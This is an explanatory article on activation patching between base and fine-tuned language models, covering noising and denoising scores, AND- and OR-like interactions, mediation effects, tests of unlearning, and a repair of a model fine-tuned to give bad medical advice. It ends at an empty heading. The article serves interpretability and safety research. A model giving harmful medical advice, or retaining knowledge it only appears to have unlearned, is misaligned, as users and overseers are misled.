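# Noising and denoising activation patching between a base model and its fine-tuned version when mechanisms are redundant

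## Copying activations between a base model and a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large, general body of data. For example, a developer can take a language model that continues almost any text and train it on a narrower set of examples so that it follows instructions, does arithmetic better, or learns a new fact. The network before this extra training is the base model. The fine-tuned model has the same architecture and differs only in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

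Comparing the two models' answers shows that a behaviour changed, but not where in the network it changed. Comparing their weights doesn't help much either, because ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly all of them slightly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts, therefore copy some of one model's activations (the values it computes internally) into the other and check whether the second model then behaves like the first. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) named this technique cross-model activation patching in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, a study of how models keep track of objects in a text.

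### The parts one can copy

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and maintains a long vector of numbers for every token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer updates it in two steps, which, leaving out a rescaling before each step, look like this:

stream after attention = stream + Attention(stream)

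stream after the MLP = stream after attention + MLP(stream after attention)

The attention step consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head brings information to the current position from earlier positions but never from later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step consists of thousands of neurons and works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the stream at the final position.

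Patching is practical because each head or neuron adds a vector to the residual stream rather than replacing it. An experimenter can therefore replace one term in the sum and leave the other terms of that layer unchanged. A neuron's vector is a fixed direction multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires. Because heads and neurons both add to the residual stream, *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a common coordinate system for them.

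A component here is any part of the network that one can patch alone, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a neuron. Its activation is the vector or number it outputs on a particular input, which varies from prompt to prompt, unlike the weights.

### One patch, step by step

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model on documents about an invented town, Halvern, whose mayor is called Ines. Given the prompt "The mayor of Halvern is called", the fine-tuned model continues with "Ines". The base model has never come across Halvern and slightly favours "Peter". To test whether, say, head 5 in layer 14 carries the new fact, an experimenter would do the following:

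1. Run the fine-tuned model on the prompt and save the output of head 5 in layer 14 at the last position. The fine-tuned model is the donor here.
2. Run the base model, the recipient, on exactly the same prompt. Up to layer 14 this is an ordinary run.
3. When the run reaches head 5 in layer 14, discard the output that the base model has just computed and insert the saved one.
4. Let the rest of the network run. The later layers use the base model's weights, but the stream they process now contains the donor's contribution.
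5. Compare the output with that of the unpatched base model.

The experimenter then repeats the procedure for every other component of interest.

In the fourth step, the recipient model's later heads and MLP layers are recomputed, so the measured effect includes their response to the inserted activation but does not involve the donor's later layers. The donor computed the saved activation from its own earlier layers, so the activation also includes the effects of any change that fine-tuning made upstream of the head. A head's activation can therefore change even if its weights did not.

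Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, stores the donor's whole residual stream after a given layer and overwrites the recipient's at chosen positions, such as only the tokens of a text the model has to judge, or only the tokens of the question that follows it. If the patch covers all positions, the result is the donor's lower layers joined to the recipient's upper layers. *Alignment is Localized*, a 2025 study of models trained on human preferences, also exchanges a full layer's states between the base and the tuned model. A patch that large gives little information about individual heads, and a common approach is to start with large patches and then narrow down.

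Patching a model's own state back into itself is also a quick way to check the software, since any change in the output scores means the experiment has a bug. Zhou (2026) does this in *Same Targets, Different Computation* and gets the original scores exactly.

### Two prompts or two models

The more familiar kind of activation patching runs a single model, with the same weights, on two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) introduces it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves an activation from the Louvre run, inserts it into the Colosseum run, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Researchers usually call the prompt that produces the behaviour of interest the clean prompt and the other one the corrupted prompt.

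Cross-model patching turns this around: the input is fixed and the weights differ. One practical gain is that the token positions match automatically, whereas two prompts need some care to line up. (Once the models start generating their own text they will diverge, so the experimenter has to hold the text fixed up to the point of measurement.)

More importantly, a positive result can only identify a component whose activation differs between the donor and the recipient. A patch shifts the recipient's stream by the donor's activation minus the recipient's, so where the two are equal it has no effect, however much the behaviour depends on that component. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two prompts that ask which country a person leads, one about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden. Patching between them finds the components that handle Merkel as opposed to Biden, but misses those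 that establish that the answer should be a country, because both runs use those components in the same way.

The same holds between models. In the Halvern example, some head presumably carries the name of the town to the end of the prompt. The fine-tuned model needs this head to answer, so setting its output to zero would probably break the answer. But the base model may well have the same head doing the same thing, and then patching it in either direction has no effect. Cross-model patching therefore identifies only the places where the two models differ in a way that matters for the prompts tested, though it is easy to misread these as everything the behaviour uses.

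### Denoising, noising and their scores

The experimenter can choose either model as the recipient. For a behaviour that the model gained in fine-tuning, such as naming the mayor, the two choices are:

- **Denoising:** patch from the fine-tuned model into the base model and see how much of the behaviour appears.
- **Noising:** patch from the base model into the fine-tuned model and see how much of the behaviour disappears.

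The names "noising" and "denoising" come from the one-model setting, where denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run. Neither method adds random noise, though a separate technique does add it to the model's input. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) patches in both directions between base models and their fine-tuned versions and draws the same parallel. Patching into the base model, like denoising, tests whether the copied activations are enough to produce the behaviour, while patching into the fine-tuned model, like noising, tests whether the behaviour survives when that model's own activations are replaced.

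Comparing the directions requires a measure of the behaviour, and a common choice is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference here is the logit of "Ines" minus the logit of "Peter". Heimersheim and Nanda favour this measure because a component that adds a vector to the stream also adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference. In contrast, the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. When there is no obvious pair of tokens to compare, one can use Zhou's method, which runs both models up to the first position where their top predictions differ and takes those two tokens.

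The denoising score D is the share of the gap between the two models that one denoising patch closes:

D = (patched base − base) / (fine-tuned − base)

The noising score N is the share of the gap that one noising patch removes:

N = (fine-tuned − patched fine-tuned) / (fine-tuned − base)

In both formulas each word stands for that model's logit difference, or for whatever other measure the experimenter has chosen. The numerator of N runs from the fine-tuned model downwards, so that a loss of the behaviour counts as positive. Here are some invented numbers for the head in layer 14:

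| Run | Logit difference, "Ines" minus "Peter" |
|---|---|
| Base model | −1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 5 |
| Base model with the fine-tuned model's head output | 2 |
| Fine-tuned model with the base model's head output | 4 |

The gap between the two models is 5 − (−1) = 6. Denoising raises the base model from −1 to 2, so D = 3/6 = 0.5. Noising lowers the fine-tuned model from 5 to 4, so N = 1/6, or about 0.17. This head's estimated share of the change is therefore half with denoising but only a sixth with noising.

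A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means that it made the recipient match the other model. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. Laubrock, who reports the same kind of share as a percentage, notes that such values mean the patched model lies outside the range of the two original models.

Earlier work has used ratios of the same form as D. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses a one-model version, with the corrupted run in place of the base model and the clean run in place of the fine-tuned one. Sun and colleagues divide by the gap between two models, as D does. They compute the ratio for each input and then average, which is reasonable as long as the models differ clearly on every input. If the models barely differ on a prompt, the denominator is close to zero and that prompt's ratio can dominate the average.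 In that case, it's safer to divide the average shift by the average gap.

Published results often need converting to D before they can be compared. In one of Loos and Eberle's experiments, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time and its base model 0.0%. The base model reached 4.8% when it used the fine-tuned model's stored attention keys and values (the form in which earlier tokens influence later ones), so D is about 0.67. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that patching along just 16 directions in the base model's activations recovers about 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. This figure is not D, because it is a share of the fine-tuned model's performance rather than of the gap between the two models. The base model starts at 36.3% accuracy, so a patch that did nothing would still "recover" more than a third of the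 fine-tuned model's accuracy, while D would be 0.

### Why an activation from one model works in the other

This method requires the two models to use roughly the same internal coordinates, because an activation has an effect only through the layers that process it. If the fine-tuned model encoded "Ines" along one direction of the residual stream and the base model used a very different one, the base model's later layers would not process the inserted activation as "Ines", and a D of 0 would be no evidence about the head.

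There is no reason to expect the activation coordinates of two networks to match if they were trained separately from different random starting weights. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found that the neurons of such networks do not line up. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) compares two image models of the same width with different pretraining data and concludes that models can organise their inputs with much the same geometry but express it in different coordinates.

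Fine-tuning is a more favourable case because it starts from the base model's weights. Every head and neuron already takes its input from particular directions and adds its output along others. To switch to new directions, all the layers would have to change together, and the training objective doesn't reward that. Most directions therefore probably stay the same, though the model uses them somewhat differently. Prakash and colleagues remark that their fine-tuned models could have used entirely different subspaces, but the models' activations turned out to be compatible with the base model.

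Zhou tested the assumption fairly directly in five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, by measuring how much more the tuned model's upper layers contribute when they receive input from its own lower layers rather than the base model's. Zhou fitted the best rotation between the two models' activation spaces on half of the prompts and took the measurement on the other half. The difference in contribution was 1.609 logits without the rotation and 1.615 with it. If fine-tuning had rotated the space as a whole, correcting for the rotation should have changed the result visibly.

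Laubrock offers two further checks. The first uses centred kernel alignment, a standard similarity measure that ignores rotations by design and so cannot rule them out. In the second, more informative check, Laubrock joined nearly complete models to each other's outermost parts, for instance all the layers of one checkpoint to the output stage of another. The sensitivity of the model's judgments stayed within 0.05 of the original in 15 of 16 cases.

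*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studies backtracking, in which a reasoning model stops to reconsider an earlier step. A direction computed from the base model's activations reliably triggers backtracking when added to the reasoning model. Neither this direction nor the one computed from the reasoning model triggers it in the base model. Two models can therefore share coordinates and still differ in how their later layers use the same vector. Models can also share coordinates only partly, and *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that the coordinates rotate between checkpoints of a single training run. This is a reason to test a given pair of models before relying on its scores.

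The same component can score 1 on D and 0 on N, or the reverse, even though the coordinates are shared and both scores are on the same scale. This can happen without any fault in the experiment.

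## What each direction shows for OR-like, AND-like and additive differences

Noising and denoising can give different results even in a circuit with three components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine such a circuit, with components A, B and C, inside a much larger network. A and B send their outputs to C, and only C affects the network's answer. In one version, C switches on only if A and B are both on (C = A AND B). In the other, C switches on if either is on (C = A OR B). The experimenter patches one component at a time between a clean and a corrupted prompt.

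In the AND circuit, A and B are both off in the corrupted run. Denoising only one of them leaves the other off, so C stays off and the answer doesn't change. Noising starts from the clean run, where both are on, and switching off either one switches off C. In the OR circuit, denoising either A or B switches C on, but noising only one of them has no effect because the other keeps C on.

| Circuit | Denoising finds | Noising finds |
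|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C | A, B and C |
| C = A OR B | A, B and C | C |

(The original's paragraph on the OR circuit twice has "denoising" where the argument requires "noising".) Both directions find C in both circuits, because A and B affect the answer only through C.

The same argument holds for two models. Suppose that training on the Halvern documents changed the outputs of two attention heads, A and B, and that a later neuron, C, reads both and raises the logit of "Ines". If both heads learned to bring the mayor's name to the last position, and either one is enough to activate C, then the difference between the models is OR-like, meaning that any one of the changed paths can produce it. If instead A now marks the town as Halvern, B now marks the question as one about a mayor, and C fires only when it receives both signals, then the difference is AND-like, meaning that it appears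 only when all the changed paths are present.

Denoising alone would identify heads A and B in the OR-like case and neither head in the AND-like case. Noising alone would give the opposite results, even when both experiments are done correctly. Both methods would identify neuron C, whose activation already contains the effect of the two heads.

Heimersheim and Nanda also give a more concrete AND circuit, for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the mixture of the two words into "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings (input vectors) of both words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring any of the other components gives the neuron only one of the two words it requires.

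### One function behind both scores

Real components are rarely just on or off, so this part restates the result for graded effects. The restatement follows algebraically from the definitions of D and N, not from experiments.

This analysis covers all the components whose changes matter for the behaviour. It assumes for now that none of them feeds into another and that the rest of the network, including any joining neuron, works the same way in both models. For any set S of these components, f(S) is the behaviour when the components in S have their fine-tuned activations and the rest of these components have their base activations. f uses the same scale as D, so the base model gives f(none) = 0 and the fine-tuned model gives f(all) = 1.

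Denoising component i gives the base model one fine-tuned activation, so

D_i = f(i)

Noising component i leaves the fine-tuned model with every changed activation except that one. The behaviour that survives is f(all but i), and the share lost is

N_i = 1 − f(all but i)

Put differently, D_i is what component i contributes if it is the first change to arrive, and N_i is what it contributes if it is the last. There is no general reason for the two to be equal. Their difference is the interaction:

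N_i − D_i = f(all) − f(i) − f(all but i)

With only two components, "all but A" is simply B, and this becomes

N_A − D_A = f(AB) − f(A) − f(B)

Swapping A and B leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so both components have the same interaction. This interaction is positive if the two changes together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and negative if they have a smaller one.

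Since N_A = 1 − f(B) and f(B) = D_B, the noising score of one component is 1 minus the denoising score of the other. If an experimenter believes that two heads carry the whole change but N_A is far from 1 − D_B, either the belief is wrong or one of the assumptions above fails. There might be a third changed path, for instance.

### Graded examples

Here are three invented pairs of components:

| Difference | D for A and B | N for A and B | Interaction |
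|---|---|---|---|
| OR-like | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.3 and 0.2 | −0.5 |
| AND-like | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.9 | +0.7 |
| Additive | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 |

In the OR-like row, f(A) = 0.8 and f(B) = 0.7, so either change alone gives the base model most of the fine-tuned behaviour. Removing A from the fine-tuned model loses only 0.3 of the behaviour, because B preserves 0.7. A downstream step that adds the signals from A and B but caps the total at 1 would produce these numbers, since it would pass on 1 instead of 1.5. Attention has roughly this kind of cap, because once a head gives nearly all its attention to the right token, a further push towards that token adds very little.

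In the AND-like row, f(A) = 0.1 and f(B) = 0.2, so neither change has much effect alone, but removing A when both are present leaves only B's 0.2. A threshold could produce this pattern. For example, a neuron might sum its inputs and output the amount by which the sum exceeds 0.7. If A contributes 0.8 and B contributes 0.9, the output is 0.1 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone, and 1 with both.

In the additive row, which has no ceiling or threshold, A contributes 0.6 whether or not B is present, so noising and denoising measure the same effect size for A.

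These examples also show why we shouldn't keep only the average of the two directions. In the OR-like pair, A's average is 0.55 and B's is 0.45; in the AND-like pair, the averages are 0.45 and 0.55. The averages are almost the same although the two mechanisms are opposites. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* ranks components by this kind of average, but it also reports the two scores separately, which makes the asymmetry visible. The attention step in layer 24 ranks first, with a noising score near 0.56 and a much lower denoising score. The paper describes this layer and another attention layer as "more necessary than sufficient". In the terms used here, their interaction is positive, so they depend on other parts of the model that also differ between the two prompts.

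The head in layer 14 from the earlier Halvern example had D = 0.5 and N = 1/6, which gives an interaction of about −0.33. The noising result also means that the fine-tuned model's other changes produce 5/6 of the behaviour without this head. Both scores are needed to show that the head contributes to the behaviour but is partly replaceable.

### More than two components

With more components, N_i − D_i measures how component i interacts with all the other changes taken as one block. A score of −0.33 for the head in layer 14 means that something else can partly replace it, but that could be one other head or forty small changes spread over the network. The interaction can also differ between components, so the two directions can rank them differently.

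A less obvious problem is that interactions can cancel. Suppose three changed heads, A, B and C (C is now a head like the others, not the neuron that joins them), have these values:

| Heads with fine-tuned activations | Behaviour f |
|---|---|
| A | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 |
| A and B | 0.4 |
| A and C | 0.9 |
| B and C | 0.7 |
| A, B and C | 1.0 |

A and B overlap, so together they reach 0.4 rather than the sum of their separate effects, 0.6. A and C reinforce each other and reach 0.9 rather than 0.7. These two interactions cancel in A's scores, so A looks additive, with D = 0.3 and N = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The other two heads show that the difference isn't additive, because their scores are unequal (D = 0.3 and N = 0.1 for B, D = 0.4 and N = 0.6 for C). Equal scores for one component therefore don't guarantee that its contribution is additive, even though an additive difference always makes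 D and N equal.

### Nested differences

Noising catches the AND-like parts and denoising catches the OR-like parts, but a sweep in each direction can still miss some parts when one kind of difference is nested inside another.

Suppose that heads A and B together let the model name the mayor, and that a third head, C, learned to do the same by itself. The difference between the models is then (A AND B) OR C. Denoising C restores the answer, but denoising A or B alone does nothing because each needs the other. Noising any one head does nothing, because either C or the pair A and B remains intact. If the difference is instead (A OR B) AND C, no single denoising patch restores the answer, because A and B each need C, and C needs one of them. Noising C removes the answer, but noising A or B alone does not.

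| Difference | D for A, B and C | N for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| (A AND B) OR C | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (A OR B) AND C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Any two of the three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In both nested cases, A and B score 0 in both directions, so combining the two sweeps still misses them. In the last row, the behaviour needs any two of the three heads. Adding one head does not restore it, and removing one leaves the two it needs, so both sweeps miss all three heads.

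This happens because single patches test a component in only two settings. With three heads, A's contribution can depend on whether B, C, both or neither have their fine-tuned activations. Denoising tests A when neither does, and noising tests A when both do. In (A AND B) OR C, head A makes a difference only when B has its fine-tuned activation and C does not, which neither patch of A tests. With n components, each component has 2^(n−1) settings, and the two sweeps still cover only two of them.

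In (A AND B) OR C, noising C has no effect, which implies that the other changes are enough without C. If the experimenter knew that only A, B and C had changed, they could conclude that A and B together are enough. But in a real network, the other changes could be in any of the remaining components, and A and B have the same scores as hundreds of heads that have nothing to do with Halvern.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, prove the unnested results for a single model. They distinguish AND, OR and ADDER gates, where an ADDER gate sums its inputs. Noising and denoising both recover complete ADDER gates. Noising also recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, and denoising does the reverse. They limit the analysis to gates that connect directly to the output, because intervening gates make the effect of each one hard to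 isolate. The nested cases above fall outside that limit. They are also a problem for the practical method the paper builds on this result, which sorts connections by whether noising, denoising or both found them, and so can't sort a component that neither sweep finds.

Many automated searches leave each harmless patch in place while trying the next, instead of patching each component separately. Chen and colleagues show that such a search can find part of an OR gate by noising. Noising A changes nothing, so the search discards A. Noising B then breaks the behaviour because A is still noised, so the search keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead.

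For (A AND B) OR C, the order matters even more. If the search starts with C, it discards C and keeps both A and B. If it starts with A, it discards A, then B, and keeps only C. Each result is enough to produce the behaviour, but omits the other set of changes that would also be enough.

### Pure and total indirect effects

Epidemiologists faced the same ambiguity long before activation patching existed. They wanted to separate any direct effect of an exposure, such as a drug, on an outcome from any effect through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that separating the two requires special assumptions even after a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient spends time both with and without the exposure.

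To apply the idea here, treat fine-tuning as the exposure, the component's activation as the mediator and the behaviour as the outcome. The direct effect is then whatever fine-tuning does by routes that bypass the component. Write Y(weights, activation) for the outcome of running one model's weights with one model's activation at that component. The two patching directions become:

pure indirect effect = Y(base, fine-tuned) − Y(base, base)

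total indirect effect = Y(fine-tuned, fine-tuned) − Y(fine-tuned, base)

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect and noising measures the total indirect effect. The total effect minus the pure one is the mediated interaction:

Y(fine-tuned, fine-tuned) − Y(base, fine-tuned) − Y(fine-tuned, base) + Y(base, base)

*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* expresses the mediated interaction using the same four terms. Dividing all three quantities by the gap between the two models gives D, N and N − D.

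For the Halvern head in layer 14, the pure indirect effect is 3 logits, the total indirect effect is 1, and the mediated interaction is 1 − 3 = −2. This version doesn't require a list of changed components or any assumption about the later layers. If those layers differ between the models, the difference counts as part of what the head interacts with.

*A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* (VanderWeele, 2013) shows that what researchers often treat as the indirect effect splits into a pure indirect effect and a mediated interactive effect. The total effect of the exposure therefore has three parts. For the Halvern head, these are a pure indirect effect of 3, a pure direct effect of 5 (from −1 to 4, with the head at its base activation) and an interaction of −2, which add up to the gap of 6. The interaction belongs jointly to the head and the other changes, so it is a convention to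 credit the head with all of it, as noising does, or none of it, as denoising does.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove the correspondence between patching and these effects for one model run on two prompts. The algebra uses only the four outcomes, so the proof also works for two sets of weights. They follow VanderWeele in calling the noising quantity the natural indirect effect, but Judea Pearl, who introduced that term, used it for what VanderWeele calls the pure indirect effect. Two papers can therefore use "natural indirect effect" for opposite patching directions.

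Patching lets one measure the interaction directly, because it runs one model with activations from the other. The medical equivalent would be a patient who takes a drug while the mediator stays at the level it would have had without the drug, which nobody can observe.

*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells a purely AND-like example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie. A drug activates certain proteins, and then the drug and the proteins attack the disease together. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the drug works. The indirect effect that is zero is the pure indirect effect, which corresponds to a denoising score of 0. Giving the drug but keeping the proteins inactive would remove the entire benefit, so the noising score would be 1.

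How much the interaction matters in language models varies with the task, the prompts and the model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both quantities and computed the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task whose two prompts differ in a single word. On a task that asks for the right name after a sentence like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", it was 0.919 when the second prompt only swapped the names, but 0.509 when the second prompt differed more. On the same name task, it fell to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium, where the choice of direction largely determines which heads look important.

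In the name task, a head that copies the correct name to the output has a negative interaction, while a head that helps keep the repeated name from being copied has a positive interaction.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also explain why similar prompts give similar rankings. If the output varies smoothly, the interaction is at most the product of the size of the change in the component, the size of the change in everything that bypasses it, and a measure of how curved the later computation is. The interaction is zero if either change is zero or if the two effects add.

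If a lighter round of fine-tuning made all the changes half as large, the gap between the models would shrink to about a half and the interaction in logits to about a quarter, so N − D should roughly halve. This is only a prediction about fine-tuning. The rankings above all come from pairs of prompts, and the formula assumes that the later layers are the same in both runs.

Some benchmarks for patching methods contain almost no interaction. Tracr is a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked 129 such programs and found that 99 had essentially no interaction for any component on any pair of inputs. A method that patches in only one direction can do well on these programs and still miss components in a trained model.

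Single scores also do not reliably predict the effect of a group of components. In GPT-2 small, replacing the activations of the 26 heads in the known circuit for the name task lowered the logit difference by about 4.7, while replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. If each head contributed a fixed positive amount, replacing all 144 would have lowered it more.

### What "sufficient" and "necessary" mean here

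Heimersheim and Nanda, among others, associate denoising with sufficiency and noising with necessity. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses the same labels. They are convenient shorthand, but each leaves out a condition.

If D = 1, the component's fine-tuned activation is sufficient *when everything else starts from the base model*. The base model still parses the sentence, carries the name of the town to the last position and turns the final vector into a word. A denoising score of 1 doesn't mean that the component could name the mayor without these steps.

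If N = 1, the component's fine-tuned activation is necessary *when everything else starts from the fine-tuned model*. This condition matters most when N = 0. In the OR-like Halvern case, the fine-tuned model uses both heads, since both bring "Ines" to the last position on every run. Yet N is 0 for each, because each is unnecessary as long as the other remains. Replacing both removes the behaviour entirely. Denoising has a similar limitation in an AND-like difference, where components that each have D = 0 can produce the full behaviour when patched together.

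"Necessary" is also relative to the replacement used, which here is the base model's activation. If the base model's head pushes towards "Peter", restoring that activation can destroy the answer even if setting the head to zero would do little harm. The result then shows that the head must not return to its old activation, which is weaker than showing that the model needs the head.

Whether a head is sufficient or necessary can depend on the recipient. In (A AND B) OR C, head A is neither sufficient in the base model nor necessary in the fine-tuned one, so its D and N are both 0. But A is both sufficient and necessary in a hybrid recipient where B has its fine-tuned activation and C has its base activation. In that hybrid, giving A its fine-tuned activation produces the whole behaviour, and restoring A's base activation removes all of it.

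## How the labels change when fine-tuning removes a behaviour

In the Halvern examples, fine-tuning adds a behaviour. Developers also fine-tune models to remove one, for instance so that a model stops giving dangerous instructions or forgets copyrighted text. The base model then shows the behaviour, so copying activations from it into the fine-tuned model is denoising. But the same training also adds a refusal, and for the refusal that same copy is noising. Which direction is called noising and which denoising, and therefore the labels "OR-like" and "AND-like", depend on which output the experimenter calls the behaviour.

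### The same patches under two descriptions

Suppose a base model can answer "Who wrote Middlemarch?" through either of two attention heads, A and B, each of which brings "Eliot" to the last position. If neither head does so, the model replies "I don't know". A developer fine-tunes the model to stop answering, and this turns off both heads. Copying head A's activation from the base model into the fine-tuned model restores the answer, but copying it from the fine-tuned model into the base model doesn't change the base model's answer, because head B still supplies the name.

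| One head copied | Patched model's reply | If the behaviour is answering | If the behaviour is declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base into fine-tuned | "Eliot" | Denoising, D = 1 | Noising, N = 1 |
| Fine-tuned into base | "Eliot" | Noising, N = 0 | Denoising, D = 0 |
| Label for the difference | | OR-like | AND-like |

As an ability lost, the difference is OR-like, since either head is enough for the answer. As a refusal gained, it is AND-like, since the model declines only when both heads are shut. This is one of De Morgan's laws in logic:

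not-(A or B) = not-A and not-B

De Morgan's other law, not-(A and B) = not-A or not-B, applies when the base model needs both heads, A and B, to answer. Turning off either head is then enough to make the model refuse, so the lost ability to answer is AND-like and the gained refusal is OR-like.

Graded scores follow the same rule. If a patch restores 80% of the answering, it removes 80% of the declining, so D under one description is N under the other. A head with D = 0.8 and N = 0.3 for answering has D = 0.3 and N = 0.8 for declining. Its interaction (N minus D) changes sign but not size, so a difference that is additive under one description is also additive under the other.

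All this requires the two outputs to be exact opposites, which they often aren't, because a model can also give a wrong answer. Here are some invented rates:

| Model | Right | Declines | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Fine-tuned | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Fine-tuned with base activations at one head | 20% | 10% | 70% |

The patch removes 80/90 (0.89) of the refusals but restores only 15/85 (0.18) of the correct answers. An experimenter who measured only refusals would probably report that the ability had returned.

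It's safest to report the donor, the recipient and the measured output before the gate name, because only the gate name depends on what one calls the behaviour. For example, a report can say "Copying head A from the base model into the fine-tuned model restored the right answer" before it describes head A as part of an OR gate.

### Two ways to test whether a model has forgotten

Research on unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to erase particular knowledge, includes experiments that patch in both directions between the original and unlearned models. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models to forget ten well-known concepts each, then restored parts of the original model, up to five layers at a time. Restoring MLP neuron activations in the last two or three layers gave a recovery score of 0.8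 or more. Restoring attention outputs gave scores above 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the layers, and restoring both gave a peak score above 0.9. Restoring the weights that determine what each neuron writes to the residual stream gave a score below 0.001, which suggests that unlearning had left the knowledge stored in those weights almost unchanged.

The lost knowledge may look OR-like, with 0.8 and 0.4 adding up to more than 0.9, mostly because of how the score is calculated. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error after the patch to the squared error before it, so a patch that moves every logit half of the way back cuts the squared error to a quarter and scores 0.75. If the logits move in a straight line, scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9 correspond to about 55%, 23% and 68% of the distance, and most of the apparent overlap disappears. The rest could also come from attention outputs changing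 the later neurons, which Hong and colleagues observed.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, copy activations in the opposite direction, from the unlearned model into the full model that still has the knowledge. They name both models and the output they measure, the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer. To set a reference, they first copy activations from a model that never saw the information. If the unlearned model's activations lower the log-probability as much as that model's do, the score is 1 and the knowledge counts as erased. If they don't lower it at all, the score is 0.

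In one model trained to reply "I don't know", yes/no questions scored 0.624, while all other question types, such as those about people and book titles, scored below 0.05. The model had stopped giving these answers, but its activations still carried most of what the full model needed to produce them.

A version that copied single heads would have the same problem as the *Middlemarch* example, because the full model's other head would still supply the answer even when the donor had never learned it. Lee and colleagues copy the whole residual stream at the positions that predict the answer, so one head in an earlier layer cannot compensate for another there.

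Averaging the results from the two directions makes them independent of the label, since swapping D and N leaves their mean unchanged. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) patches in both directions but reports only this mean, so readers can't tell which direction worked.

### Repairing a model that gives bad medical advice

A small exploratory experiment from August 2026 shows why these details matter. It used two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, one built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the base model's weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The experimenter gave the base and fine-tuned models the same prompt and copied activations from the base model into the fine-tuned one.

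The Qwen model has 28 layers with 28 attention heads each. Dividing each layer's MLP into eight slices of 2,368 neurons gives another 224 components, for a total of 1,008. The search went as follows:

1. Rank all the components by how much the adapter changed their weights, and keep the top 200.
2. Copy each of these alone from the base model and measure the shift towards the safe option on multiple-choice medical questions. Keep only the components with an unusually large effect.
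3. Check the survivors on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, to catch patches that simply damage the model.
4. Add components one at a time, keeping each one that improves the combined result without lowering the science score too far.

The search ended with 17 heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP slices. On 36 new medical questions, with a language model judging the written answers without knowing which condition had produced them, the results were:

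| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned with the base model's 17 heads | 27 | 8 | 1 |

The patch restored 24 of the 27 lost safe answers (0.89) and removed all 28 of the additional unsafe ones (1.0), while accuracy on the science questions stayed at 100%. These are denoising scores if the behaviour is giving safe advice and noising scores if it is giving bad advice. Including three examples of safe answers in the prompt also worked well, producing 23 safe and 9 unsafe answers. In the Llama model, copying 14 components raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for its base model. The first Llama search had stopped at 5 components, and the experimenter loosened the science limit after trying 13 settings.

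Components other than the 17 heads may matter just as much, because the search could have missed them. The first step dropped 808 components without testing them, using a ranking that poorly predicted components' effect on behaviour (the correlation was −0.167). The second step kept only components that have a clear effect alone, so it would miss the components involved if bad advice reached the output by several paths, each sufficient by itself.

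It is also unclear how specific the repair is. On the multiple-choice questions, the 17 heads moved the model 8.0 logits towards the safe option, compared with 1.5 for 17 random components. But they also raised the margin for the correct answer on the science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random set. The experimenter did not judge written answers for random sets of heads.

### The reverse copy is missing

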